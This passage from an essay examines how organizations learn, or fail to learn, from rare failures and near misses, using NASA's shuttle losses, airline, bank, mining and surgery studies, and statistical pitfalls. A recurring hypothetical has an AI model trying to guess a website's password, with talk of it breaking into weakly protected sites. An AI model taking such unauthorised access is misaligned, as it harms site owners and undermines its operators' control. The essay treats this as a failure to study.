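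When failures are rare, times are almost always good in this sense, so a sentence added to the model's standing instructions can seem proven after three months without a failure. If the group instead rewrote the instructions every week, it would have a 68% chance of seeing no failures across ten versions in a row, even if none of them helped. Levitt and March note that frequent changes make the problem of small samples worse, because the organization alters the situation before anyone can understand it, and that the result is likely to be random drift. They recommend patience, but the group would have to leave one version unchanged for about 900,000 runs, or a year and a half, before an absence of failures became good evidence that the new instructions had made any difference.

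After a failure, according to Levitt and March, supporters of the policy that was supposed to prevent it tend to conclude that the organization didn't pursue it vigorously enough, while opponents conclude that the policy was wrong. Leaders tend to credit successes to themselves and blame failures on other people or outside forces. People also tend to assume that big effects have big causes, which can mislead them when a disaster began with a worn seal or an ambiguous sentence.

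Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, describes a second route to the same result. Experience makes people both more competent and more confident, but these can grow at different speeds. If competence grows faster, people know more than they think they do. Zollo's example is the chipmaker Intel, whose managers were not sure why their factories worked so well and therefore copied every detail in new ones, down to the color of the walls. If confidence grows faster, the organization falls into what Zollo calls a *confidence trap*. For example, the American bank Banc One had converted the computer systems of many banks it had bought. When it acquired one in Colorado that was already changing systems, it tried to complete that change and its own conversion at the same time, and a long period of instability and inefficiency followed.

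The trap depends on results being hard to judge. If managers can't tell whether their past mergers went well, they may measure their skill by the number of mergers they have done.

Zollo (2009), in *Superstitious learning in strategic events*, tested the idea on a sample of US bank mergers. The first prediction was that managers who rated their past acquisitions as successes would do worse in the next one. Overconfidence could explain that pattern, but so could poor results prompting people to search for improvements, or luck averaging out. So Zollo also predicted that the relationship would grow stronger with experience, as it should if experience was feeding the overconfidence. Zollo reports that both predictions held. The effect was weaker in banks whose past acquisitions had been more varied, and in those that had systematically discussed and written down what they learned.

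The second test's result is harder to explain as luck. If luck averaged out, a bank's next merger after a run of good ones would be ordinary. That would not by itself make the merger worse than ordinary, or make the effect stronger for the most experienced banks. But the evidence is correlational and comes from one industry, and the banks that chose to write down their lessons may have been better run in other ways.

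Other research on acquisitions fits the idea that a little experience can be worse than none. Haleblian and Finkelstein studied 449 acquisitions in *The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance* and found that performance fell as buyers gained their first experience and rose again later. Buyers also did better when the new company resembled the ones they had bought before. Kim et al. (2009) likewise argue in *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience* that extreme outcomes can mislead an organization until it has been through enough of them to correct its errors.

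A bank merger is an odd stand-in for a catastrophe, because a bank chooses to merge and may do so many times. If anything, this makes the finding more worrying for operators that see a serious failure once or twice. But the comparison applies only to the group's precautions, whose results are ambiguous because they appear to succeed every day that nothing happens. The failure itself is not ambiguous, since nobody in the group doubts that trying passwords was bad.

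### A museum roof and a space shuttle

On the night of February 16, 2003, part of the roof of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad Museum's 1884 roundhouse collapsed during a blizzard that dropped more than 28 inches of snow on Baltimore. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *After a calamity a railroad museum is back on track*, the wind had swept one side of the roof bare and piled the snow on the other, behind a tall ring of windows, and the iron trusses there buckled under the weight of snow and slate. The roof landed on some of the oldest locomotives in America. The museum had to cancel a festival for the railroad's 175th anniversary, at which it had expected close to a million visitors, according to BLET, the locomotive engineers' union.

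Christianson and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Through Rare Events*, used interviews and archives to study what the museum did after the collapse. They argue that organizations learn *through* rare events more than *from* them. The collapse interrupted normal work, exposed weaknesses and showed the staff that they could do things they had never tried. In the process, the museum improved its routines for interpreting what was happening, relating to other people and reorganizing itself. It also came to see itself as an attraction rather than only a museum.

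This result is hopeful, but the staff learned what their organization was capable of, which is different from finding a cause. The explanation of the collapse came from what engineers already knew about loads on trusses. With that knowledge, they can identify uneven snow as a possible cause after a single collapse, because they can calculate how much weight a truss will bear and compare it with the weight of the snow.

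The study is itself a sample of one, as are many of the best accounts of learning from rare events. A single case can show that something is possible, so the museum would be a good counterexample to the claim that organizations can't learn from an event without precedent. A detailed case can also trace the order of events and suggest a mechanism to look for elsewhere. But it can't show how often organizations learn in this way, or whether the museum would have recovered just as well without the three routines. Researchers are also more likely to write about a museum that reopened than one that quietly closed, which makes recovery look more common than it is.

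Beck and Plowman advise organizations on how to learn from such events in a theoretical paper, which they illustrate mainly with a failure at NASA. When the space shuttle *Columbia* took off in January 2003, a piece of foam came loose and struck its wing. On the second day of the flight, video showed that this might have happened, and a working group asked for more pictures of the damaged area. Senior managers ignored or refused every request, largely because foam had struck earlier shuttles without causing a disaster. Some groups at NASA classed the foam loss as outside past experience, while others classed it as an accepted risk. Top managers gave the question to a low-status team that had no authority to get the photographs. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

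NASA had conflicting interpretations of the foam strike, but they stayed in separate parts of the organization, and the people with power never had to confront them. Beck and Plowman think middle managers should bring such interpretations together, since they hear from both the engineers below and the executives above. While an event is still developing, these managers should bring conflicting rumors and explanations into the open. Once the organization has to act, they should blend the explanations into one that people can use, rather than impose the boss's version.

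This timetable, in which people disagree first and agree later, is a practical answer to the conflict between reliability and validity. Whether it works is less certain. Beck and Plowman present it as a set of propositions, and the *Columbia* case shows only what happened without such a process. The people in the middle had recognized the need for more information, but no one above them would listen.

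### What the method demands

To learn from one event, an operator needs a record made before it knew what would matter. Levitt and March observe that much experience goes unrecorded because recording it costs too much, and that organizations sometimes declare an exception not to be a precedent, deliberately removing it from memory. An AI operator has an advantage because transcripts are cheap to keep. But a transcript of the password attempt may omit the browser version, the model's settings and the exact page the website returned, and the website may have changed by morning. Zollo's evidence from banks suggests recording the reasoning as well, including why anyone expects a precaution to work and what result would show that it doesn't.

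The operator also needs people who disagree and can safely say so. A small group whose members chose each other for their shared outlook will struggle to produce a second interpretation. Minority views can be worth keeping even after the group has rejected them. Levitt and March describe how subgroups preserve "deviant memories" of what happened, which become important again when the people in charge change.

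A sound model of the system is the hardest thing to supply. People need one to judge which details of a rich record to look at, which near-histories were really near, and which steps of a hypothetical history depend on each other. Structural engineers have long had such a model of roofs, and aviation has a good one of how two aircraft come to be in the same place. Managers who buy banks have a much weaker one. The people who run language models can describe every calculation the model performs, but they have no theory from which the group could have predicted that a page failing to load could lead to a guessed password.

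## Why do near misses so often go unnoticed or reassure people?

Most hazards produce many near misses for every accident, so near misses are the obvious way to enlarge a small sample. But they help only if people recognize them as near misses, and people often count them as successes. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, by Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, contrasts harrowing escapes, such as a firefighter getting out of a building moments before it collapses, with a much more common kind of near miss, the small failures in everyday business that do no immediate harm and often draw no comment.

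Dillon and Tinsley tested how people judge near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors read about Chris, a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft. Chris was short of time, skipped a peer review and did not follow up a possible design flaw. Each participant read one of three endings. In the first, the craft worked. In the second, the flaw caused trouble after launch, but the sun happened to be where the craft could keep sending data. In the third, the flaw caused the same trouble, the sun was in the wrong place, and the mission failed. Participants rated Chris about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after the failure.

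Chris made the same decisions every time, so a strict judge would always give them the same rating. If any two ratings should differ, it is those for the success and the near miss, because readers of the near miss, unlike readers of the success, have learned that the flaw was real. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a similar experiment in which 142 pilots rated the decisions behind fictional flights into doubtful weather that ended safely, in a close call or in a crash.

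In a second set of studies, participants themselves decided whether to keep driving a simulated Mars rover when a severe sandstorm was very likely. Everyone read that driving through such a storm carried a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Dillon and Tinsley told only some of them that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three-quarters of those participants drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

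Both groups knew that the risk was 40%. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish *calculated risk*, the probability a person would state, from *felt risk*, how dangerous the situation seems. The near misses lowered felt risk without necessarily changing calculated risk. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that people calculate risk by applying rules and feel it by association, so a storm that did no damage makes storms feel harmless. If so, giving people better numbers may not help much, since these participants already had the right number and drove anyway.

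On the whole, the drivers did not say that the risk was now lower than 40%, as they would have if they had been reasoning sensibly from new evidence. Suppose the 40% figure came from ten earlier storms, four of which had wrecked a rover's wheels, and the rover had since survived three more. The updated estimate would be four in 13, or 31%.

### "Almost happened" and "did not happen"

The same near miss can also frighten people, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risks. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to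 spend money or effort on precautions. The pattern held in all three settings and among participants with different levels of real experience of the hazards.

Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes *resilient* from *vulnerable* near misses. If trees happen to stop a mudslide just short of a house, the owner can conclude that the house is well protected (resilient) or that luck saved it (vulnerable). Which conclusion people draw tends to depend on the details they hear about the event. For the password attempt, the resilient version is that the website kept the model out, and the vulnerable version is that the model would have broken into any site with a weak password.

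It is less clear that describing a near miss as a narrow escape makes people more careful than they would have been had they heard nothing. In a hurricane experiment reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that people who read about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who read about one with obvious damage or about none at all. In *Interpreting near misses*, the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman summarizes the research as showing that "vulnerable" near misses, those that look like narrow escapes, leave people about as cautious as if they had heard nothing. An organization that retells its near misses as narrow escapes may therefore only be undoing the harm of presenting them as successes.

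The researchers have offered several accounts of what changes in people's minds after a near miss, none of which requires people to revise their estimate of the odds. Dillon thinks a resilient near miss makes the consequences seem milder rather than less likely. In the 2015 experiment, a harmless near miss raised people's general optimism, which accounted for part of the drop in precautions, while their taste for risk stayed the same. A gambling experiment, *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses*, found that narrowly avoiding a large loss made players feel luckier.

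Most of this evidence comes from people reading stories or playing games, and real close calls can have the opposite effect. Shum and Xin (2022), in *Time-Varying Risk Aversion?*, used a phone app to follow drivers and found that after a near-miss accident they drove about 13 kilometers less and cut their highway use by 43%. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* reports that in farming, some studies find that close calls make people more careful and others find that they make people less careful, and that the caution may fade with time. Someone who reads in a log that a model was refused access never gets the fright that shows a driver how close a crash was.

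### When a near miss should reassure

Sandman makes a reasonable case for people who aren't alarmed by near misses. Safety professionals know roughly how many near misses a dangerous habit produces for each accident, so to them more near misses mean that an accident is more likely. Most other people don't know this ratio, so they take each near miss as evidence that the habit rarely causes an accident. If workers have "almost exploded the tank" hundreds of times and it has never exploded, perhaps the tank's protections work.

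The first near miss should worry people, but the hundredth can fairly reassure them if conditions have not changed. The accident rate is the rate of dangerous events multiplied by the chance that each one ends in harm. A harmless near miss raises the estimated rate of dangerous events and lowers the estimated chance of harm. For someone who begins with no opinion about the chance of harm, a standard rule estimates it as 1/(n + 2) after n harmless events. The first near miss therefore lowers the estimate only from one in two to one in three. It may also show people that an event they thought never happened does happen, in which case their estimate of the accident rate should rise sharply. By the hundredth near miss, the estimated chance of harm is one in 102, and another near miss barely changes the estimated accident rate.

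In the experiments, and perhaps in most organizations, people feel reassured far too early. They may also be wrong to assume that conditions are the same as before. In Sandman's example, hospital nurses often breach infection-control rules without anyone falling ill, and they learn that breaches are usually harmless. This holds until a virus such as Ebola arrives and makes the same breaches much more dangerous.

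### What personal experience leaves out

People can also underrate a rare danger even when they have had no near misses to mislead them. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave two groups the same gambles. One group read the odds. The other clicked on two buttons to sample each option's outcomes for as long as they liked, then made one real choice. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled the outcomes.

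This happened partly because people sampled so little. They typically clicked about 15 times per problem, or seven or eight times per button. An outcome with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven clicks almost half the time. A 2018 review by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, covering more than 70,000 choices, found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap between the two groups. Some gap remained even when people had seen every outcome in its true proportion, so they also seem to give rare outcomes less weight than their own experience warrants.

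A made-up example shows how small samples can mislead most of a workforce. Suppose a shortcut saves an hour each time, but one time in 100 it causes an accident that wastes 200 hours. On average, workers lose two hours for every hour they save. After each worker has used it 50 times, about 60% have had no accident, 31% have had one and 9% have had more. Workers with one accident have seen a rate of 2%, twice the true rate. The majority have seen a rate of zero and think the shortcut has no downside. The average across the workforce is exactly 1%, but no single worker has seen that rate, so they would have to combine their records to find it.

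People who have had the accident can make the opposite mistake and become too cautious. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. In their model, a learner repeatedly chooses between options and returns more often to those that have produced good results. If early results make an option look better than it is, the learner keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake. But the learner avoids an option that looks worse than it is, and so never gets the results that would correct that impression. Learning therefore produces a bias against risky and unfamiliar options, even when they are as good as the alternatives.

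The bias can be severe. In a simple example, learners choose between an option that gains or loses one point with equal probability and an alternative that always pays zero. They start with the first option and give it up for good as soon as its running total falls below zero. Half quit after one try, 75% within ten, and 92% within 100. All of them eventually quit, though both options pay the same on average. Denrell and March found that slower learners, who react less to each result, are less biased.

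For rare failures, the hot stove effect can be both useful and harmful. If the imaginary group bans its model from government websites, the ban prevents some break-ins but also stops the group from collecting evidence. Unless the group tests the model on fake government websites, it will never find out whether the real ones had anything to do with the problem.

### Hazards that nobody is looking for

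One reason near misses go unnoticed is that people tend to overlook rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people who almost never find anything become quick to decide that nothing is there.

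Experts also overlook what they are not looking for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. The test is slightly unfair because a gorilla is unlike anything radiologists train to find, but an AI model's strangest behavior may be just as unlike anything its operator thought to look for.

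Hazards on construction sites are more ordinary, but Albert, Hallowell and colleagues have repeatedly found that crews recognize fewer than half of those in their upcoming work. Crews readily think of falls and moving vehicles, but more often miss stored pressure or chemicals, which give no visible sign of danger. Formal plans list more of the hazards, but not all. Carter and Smith (2006), in *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, compared written work plans on three British projects with the hazards that they could have listed. The plans listed 90% of these hazards on a nuclear project, 73% on a railway project and 67% on a project that combined railway and general construction.

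One remedy is to give crews a list of energy sources, such as gravity, pressure, electricity and radiation, and ask what each could do on that day's job. Hallowell and colleagues found that crews then identify considerably more hazards. But a list can also make people overlook whatever it leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. With the full diagram, people put 8% of cases under "all other problems". Removing several major branches should have raised that share to 47%, but people who saw the shortened diagram put it at 14%. Professional mechanics made a similar mistake.

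Another remedy is to show searchers the rare target more often. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses, and airport security services insert images of fake weapons into real X-rays for much the same reason. A review of AI transcripts could include known bad ones to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they miss. Careful review is worth the effort because some AI incidents of 2026 went unnoticed in logs.

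Leaders can also influence whether people recognize near misses. Research into NASA's safety climate, co-written by Madsen and reported in Design World, used a database of in-flight anomalies on unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. People recognized more near misses when leaders stressed the project's importance and put safety ahead of other goals such as efficiency. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) studied similar messages in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*. An organization whose leaders send such messages should expect to count more near misses even as it becomes safer.

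### O-rings and foam

Before each of NASA's two shuttle disasters, trained people noticed near misses, recorded them and became used to them. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. It was colder that morning than at any earlier launch, and a joint in the right booster failed to seal.

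The design did not allow for hot gas to damage the rings. Engineers found the first damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and blamed small holes in the putty that protected the ring. When damage reappeared in 1984, they ran tests and calculations, which indicated that gas could eat away only a limited depth of rubber and that a ring would still seal with more damage than that. They then accepted damage within that limit, believing they had a safety margin. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that gas had blown past the first ring in two joints. That April, the first ring in a nozzle joint failed completely and gas damaged the second. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for every flight through *Challenger*'s last.

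The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to calling this a safety margin. Gas was never supposed to touch the ring, so if it has eaten a third of the way through, the engineers no longer understand what limits the damage and can't count the remaining two-thirds as a margin. Feynman compared relying on it to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

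In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the *normalization of deviance*. People accept something that departs from their own standards, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the standard for judging the next one. Vaughan repeatedly found the same sequence in NASA's records. Engineers saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged that the risk had increased, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched. She concluded that for years the engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules and believed the booster joint was safe. Many earlier accounts of the accident had blamed managers for knowingly breaking the rules to keep to a schedule.

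The drivers in the Mars rover experiments felt safer but still stated the same risk, whereas NASA's engineers also changed the calculated risk, in documents that colleagues reviewed and signed. An organization that relies on written analysis to correct people's feelings may find that the analysis has shifted in the same direction. Near misses can reassure households too. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* cites research on the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, which found that residents who had escaped serious damage tended to assume that the aftershocks would also do them little harm.

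After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the joint, and it did not cause another accident, but NASA continued to accept damage. The shuttle's specifications also did not allow debris to hit the craft, yet pieces of insulating foam came off its fuel tank on most flights. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), photographs showed foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with suitable images. Technicians repaired the damaged tiles between flights, and NASA gradually came to treat foam as a maintenance problem rather than a danger to the crew.

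The foam that hit *Columbia* in January 2003 came from a ramp near the front of the tank. NASA had lost foam from that ramp on at least six earlier flights, all of which landed safely. Those landings were weak evidence of safety, because even if each loss had a 39% chance of destroying the shuttle, all six flights would still land safely about 5% of the time. The last of these losses was in October 2002, two flights before *Columbia*'s, when a piece hit one of the boosters. Managers asked for an analysis of the cause but let the shuttle keep flying, and they postponed the analysis deadline until after *Columbia* was due to land.

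### How clear were the warnings?

These histories are easier to follow when the reader knows how they end. Sandman points out that after every serious accident, investigators look for earlier near misses and almost always find some, while nobody catalogs the near misses that no accident followed. If a tank explodes, Sandman would ask whether it had more near misses than tanks that did not explode. Foam was one of many risks NASA had accepted on the shuttle. By the *Columbia* board's count, the shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and NASA had granted waivers for more than 3,000 of them.

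Vaughan describes the warning signals from the shuttle's O-rings as mixed, because flights with damage alternated with flights without any. Some signals were weak, because each had a plausible local explanation, such as bad putty. Eventually they became routine, because damage was frequent and engineers had predicted it. Anyone who wanted to ground the shuttle in 1984 would have needed a reason that did not also apply to hundreds of other problems.

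The temperature records show one limit of this objection. NASA had recovered and inspected the boosters from 23 flights before *Challenger*'s last. On seven of them, the type of joint that later failed had shown damage. All four flights launched below 65°F had this damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would have damage is about one in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 65°F cutoff comes from looking at the results and an engineer could have compared many things besides temperature. But engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, already suspected that cold made the rubber in the joints too stiff to seal.

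On the evening before the launch, those engineers argued by telephone for waiting until it was at least 53°F, but their own managers overruled them after NASA objected. When the participants discussed temperature, they considered only flights with damaged joints. One of these had launched at 75°F, so temperature seemed to matter little. The seven near misses were enough to point to a cause, but only when compared with records of the undamaged flights, all of which had launched in warmer weather. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later replied to critics of the charts that the engineers did not have all the temperatures that night.

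## Do organizations learn more from their own failures or from other people's?

NASA became used to its own near misses twice, but two cases can't show how often organizations learn from theirs. Researchers have looked for a broader answer in the accident records of whole industries. They usually count the past failures of each company and of its competitors, then check whether higher counts are followed by better performance than the company's size, age and other circumstances would predict. They call improvement after a company's own failures *direct* learning and improvement after its competitors' failures *vicarious* learning.

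Taken at face value, these studies suggest that companies learn from both their own failures and other companies'. But a company's record can improve for many reasons besides learning, and one common method of analysis can produce apparent evidence of learning even from random numbers.

### Learning from one's own failures

Some of the most encouraging evidence that organizations learn from their own failures comes from rockets and coal mines. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai examined whether an organization's past failures make its next orbital launch more likely to succeed. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. They found that organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot what they learned from failures more slowly.

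Rocket launches suit this kind of research because failures are hard to conceal, as University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) notes. They are less useful as a guide to rare events because about one launch in 11 failed. At that rate, an organization launching monthly could expect about one failure a year.

Fatal mining accidents are a closer match. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, studied disasters in American coal mines. After a fatal accident, another became about 85% less likely, according to Brigham Young University, but the effect faded and was gone after five years. If a mine would otherwise have a fatal accident every ten years, the effect could be gone before the next one was due.

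Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, analyzed 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Incidents are less serious than accidents but affect safety or could affect it. Airlines averaged about four of these events per 100,000 departures each year. Those with more events in the previous three years went on to have a slightly lower rate. Five extra events went with a drop of about 0.2 in that rate.

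The variety of causes mattered much more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and measured variety with the formula

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. The result is zero if all the causes belong to one category, and it rises as they spread evenly over more categories. Four causes from four categories score 1.39. A typical difference between airlines (one standard deviation) in the variety of causes across their recent events went with a drop of 1.66 events per 100,000 departures. Once the analysis included this variety, the number of past events no longer had a clear effect.

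An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how variety among accidents might help an airline learn. The airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without having the ice removed from the plane. In the other, mechanics checked an engine warning light and forgot to replace some covers, so both engines lost oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated, but a closer look showed that the airline had been pressing everyone to leave on time. Either accident alone might have looked like individual carelessness. Two failures that differ in almost every respect share few irrelevant features, so whatever they have in common stands out.

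Variety only gives an organization the chance to make this connection. BP had accidents at a refinery and a pipeline and still missed what they had in common.

The result may also have another explanation. An airline with one serious maintenance problem will keep having accidents with similar causes until it fixes the problem. In that case, the similarity is a symptom of the unsolved problem, and variety itself doesn't help airlines learn. Haunschild and Sullivan also report a finding compatible with this explanation. Airlines that had repeatedly had accidents with a particular cause did not go on to have fewer with that cause, except when the accidents had only one cause. Under either explanation, an operator that keeps seeing the same failure has reason to worry.

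Severity has a less consistent effect. Organizations can devote more resources to investigating a disaster than a near miss. NASA postponed its analysis of the foam loss of October 2002, but after *Columbia* broke up, investigators went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business. Madsen and Desai found that the size of a failure influenced how well launch organizations learned. But across all the airlines Haunschild and Sullivan studied, those whose past events were more severe later had more events. The reverse was true of airlines that flew only one or a few types of aircraft.

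### Learning from other people's failures

Airlines also seem to learn from each other's accidents. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, used US records from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines improved after their own accidents and after those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses, but only when the danger was obvious.

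According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, an airline learns from a near miss only if it belongs to a category the airline recognizes and people know that this category has caused accidents before. Steep, fast "slam dunk" landings had worked for Southwest Airlines, so they caused little alarm until March 2000, when a plane landing this way in Burbank, California, ran through a metal fence and stopped near a gas station.

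Most of the accidents that make a category look dangerous will have happened to other airlines, whichever airline is looking. So other organizations' accidents can help an organization learn from its own near misses. If the imaginary group had read about a model that guessed a password correctly and did serious damage, it would find it harder to call its own case a fluke.

An organization can also use other people's records to judge whether its own numbers are unusual. Georgetown University describes a month of surveillance at four airports, during which aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times in Atlanta, eight times at New York's Kennedy airport, six times in Minneapolis and five times in Memphis. Memphis had the fewest cases but by far the least traffic, so its rate was about 30 per 100,000 encounters between aircraft, compared with five to nine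 at the others. Safety staff in Memphis could not have known this was high from their own five cases alone. Even with the comparison, five cases are few, and the high rate could reflect either danger or skill.

Companies may need outside experience most when their own methods have stopped working. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate strayed from the level it aimed for, the railroad benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads, which an isolated railroad would not have. Dahlin and Baum's explanation is that a company close to its target makes small adjustments to its existing practices, while one far from its target searches more widely.

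Some companies appear to learn little from the rest of their industry. Haunschild and Sullivan compared specialist airlines, which flew one or a few types of aircraft, with generalists, which flew many. The specialists improved after events with varied causes, but the industry's accumulated experience had no clear effect on them. The generalists showed the opposite pattern. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that generalists may have departments for studying industry data and may face more regulatory pressure.

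This comparison is weaker evidence about vicarious learning than it seems. The measure of industry experience was the total miles all airlines had flown, which rises every year as aircraft improve and rules become stricter. The generalists may have benefited from those changes without studying anyone else's accidents. The specialists, which learned mainly from their own experience, averaged 7.4 events per 100,000 departures, compared with 2.8 for the generalists, though many specialists were also much smaller.

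#### Nearby failures and familiar ones

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, looked at whether US commercial banks became more likely to survive after other institutions got into trouble. Local failures and near-failures helped more than distant ones, even when the local institution was a thrift, a savings institution in a related but separate industry. Some of the benefit may come from competition instead of learning, because a bank that closes leaves customers for its neighbors. Near-failures are better evidence of learning because the troubled bank stays open.

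Heart surgeons also seem to learn from the failures of nearby colleagues, but to do worse after their own. From 1999 to 2009, 71 surgeons in Massachusetts performed about 6,500 operations of a new, less invasive kind, and about 3% of the patients died in the hospital. When a surgeon's own past patient deaths were higher by a typical amount (again, one standard deviation), the odds that a patient would die were 76% higher. When deaths among the patients of colleagues at the same hospital were higher by a similar amount, the odds were more than a third lower, though the evidence for this was weaker. Deaths at other hospitals had no detectable effect.

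One explanation is that people tend to blame their own failures on bad luck and other people's on bad decisions, so they look for lessons only in other people's failures. Failure may also disrupt the work that follows. Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos (2020), in *The effect of failure on performance over time*, found that recent failures harmed performance in heart surgery, but less when team members already knew one another.

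The Massachusetts surgeons did learn more from their own failures when they had more past successes, or when their colleagues had failed too. People's own experience and that of others can therefore reinforce each other. Perhaps a surgeon who has watched three good colleagues lose patients during the same step of an operation finds it easier to admit that the step is a problem.

But organizations may not use the information they have about other people's failures. Mitsuhashi (2012) studied errors at Japanese nuclear plants and found that operators learned less from an outside event when it was almost identical to one they already knew about. This could explain why companies repeat mistakes others have already made. A fifth report of a familiar problem may seem to add nothing new, but it is good evidence that the problem keeps happening.

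Reports can also be hard to interpret. Makers of medical devices in the United States can search a public database called MAUDE for problems with competitors' products. Some reports arrive late, and a report that a patient suffered harm while using a device doesn't establish that the device was at fault. To learn from the reports, a company has to pick out the useful warnings, which requires already knowing a good deal about similar devices.

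### Improvement without learning

Much of the evidence for direct learning relies on a statistical method that can show learning where there is none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests this method, which predicts each outcome from the running totals of past successes and failures, on simulated organizations that never learn. In one simulation, an organization makes 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of what happened before. The method should find a statistically significant effect about 5% of the time, but it does so about half the time. In one example, each past failure seems to lower the chance of another by three percentage points, though the true chance never changes.

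Cutting the record after every failure shows why. Within each piece, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes grows, and the piece ends with a failure. So for any given number of past failures, more past successes seem to make failure more likely. Since the overall failure rate isn't rising, the method offsets this by making each past failure appear to reduce the chance of another. Using totals that only ever grow also makes the usual tests of statistical significance too lenient.

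*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the launch, railroad and airline studies among those that use similar methods. It doesn't repeat their analyses, and it notes that their other variables may reduce the problem. But it uses US liver transplant records to show how large the problem can be. The standard method produced strong evidence that hospitals learned from patients who died within a day of surgery, but the apparent effect was only half as large as the one it produced in random data.

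A better method is to look at a fixed number of recent operations. When a patient died within a day of surgery, the risk for the hospital's next transplant patient was 0.7 percentage points above the normal level of about 1%. Earlier deaths made no clear difference. These results show no sign of learning, but the test could only detect lessons that hospitals learned quickly. It covered only the previous ten operations, which took about three months on average, and a serious investigation can take longer.

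The objection weakens some findings more than others. It should matter less for learning from competitors' failures, because their totals don't include the company's own failures, although those totals can still rise in step with other changes, such as better technology. Haunschild and Sullivan counted only events from the previous three years, which is close to the remedy recommended in the critique. The flaw also can't explain why surgeons did worse after their own failures, because it would make them seem to do better. But that result could occur without any effect of failure if a surgeon's skills were declining or their patients were getting sicker in ways the records didn't capture.

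#### Regression to the mean

Accident rates also tend to fall after bad years by chance alone. Suppose 100 airlines average two incidents a year each, the incidents are purely due to luck, and none of the airlines learns anything. In a typical year, about 14 airlines will have four or more incidents, with an average of 4.5. The following year, those 14 will average two again. Their incidents will have fallen by more than half, and each airline may credit whatever it changed after the bad year.

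Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing each company with similar ones that had an ordinary year. Comparing it with its own long-run average is less reliable, especially over a short period, because the bad year raises that average and makes the other years look good.

Haunschild and Sullivan considered whether regression to the mean could explain the drop in repeat accidents with a single cause. They rejected it because chance should have produced the same drop in accidents with several causes, and it did not. Chance also seems a poor explanation for the coal-mining result, because it would return a mine's accident rate to normal immediately and leave it there. A rate that falls below normal and drifts back over five years suggests that something changed at the mine and then wore off.

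#### Other reasons for a better record

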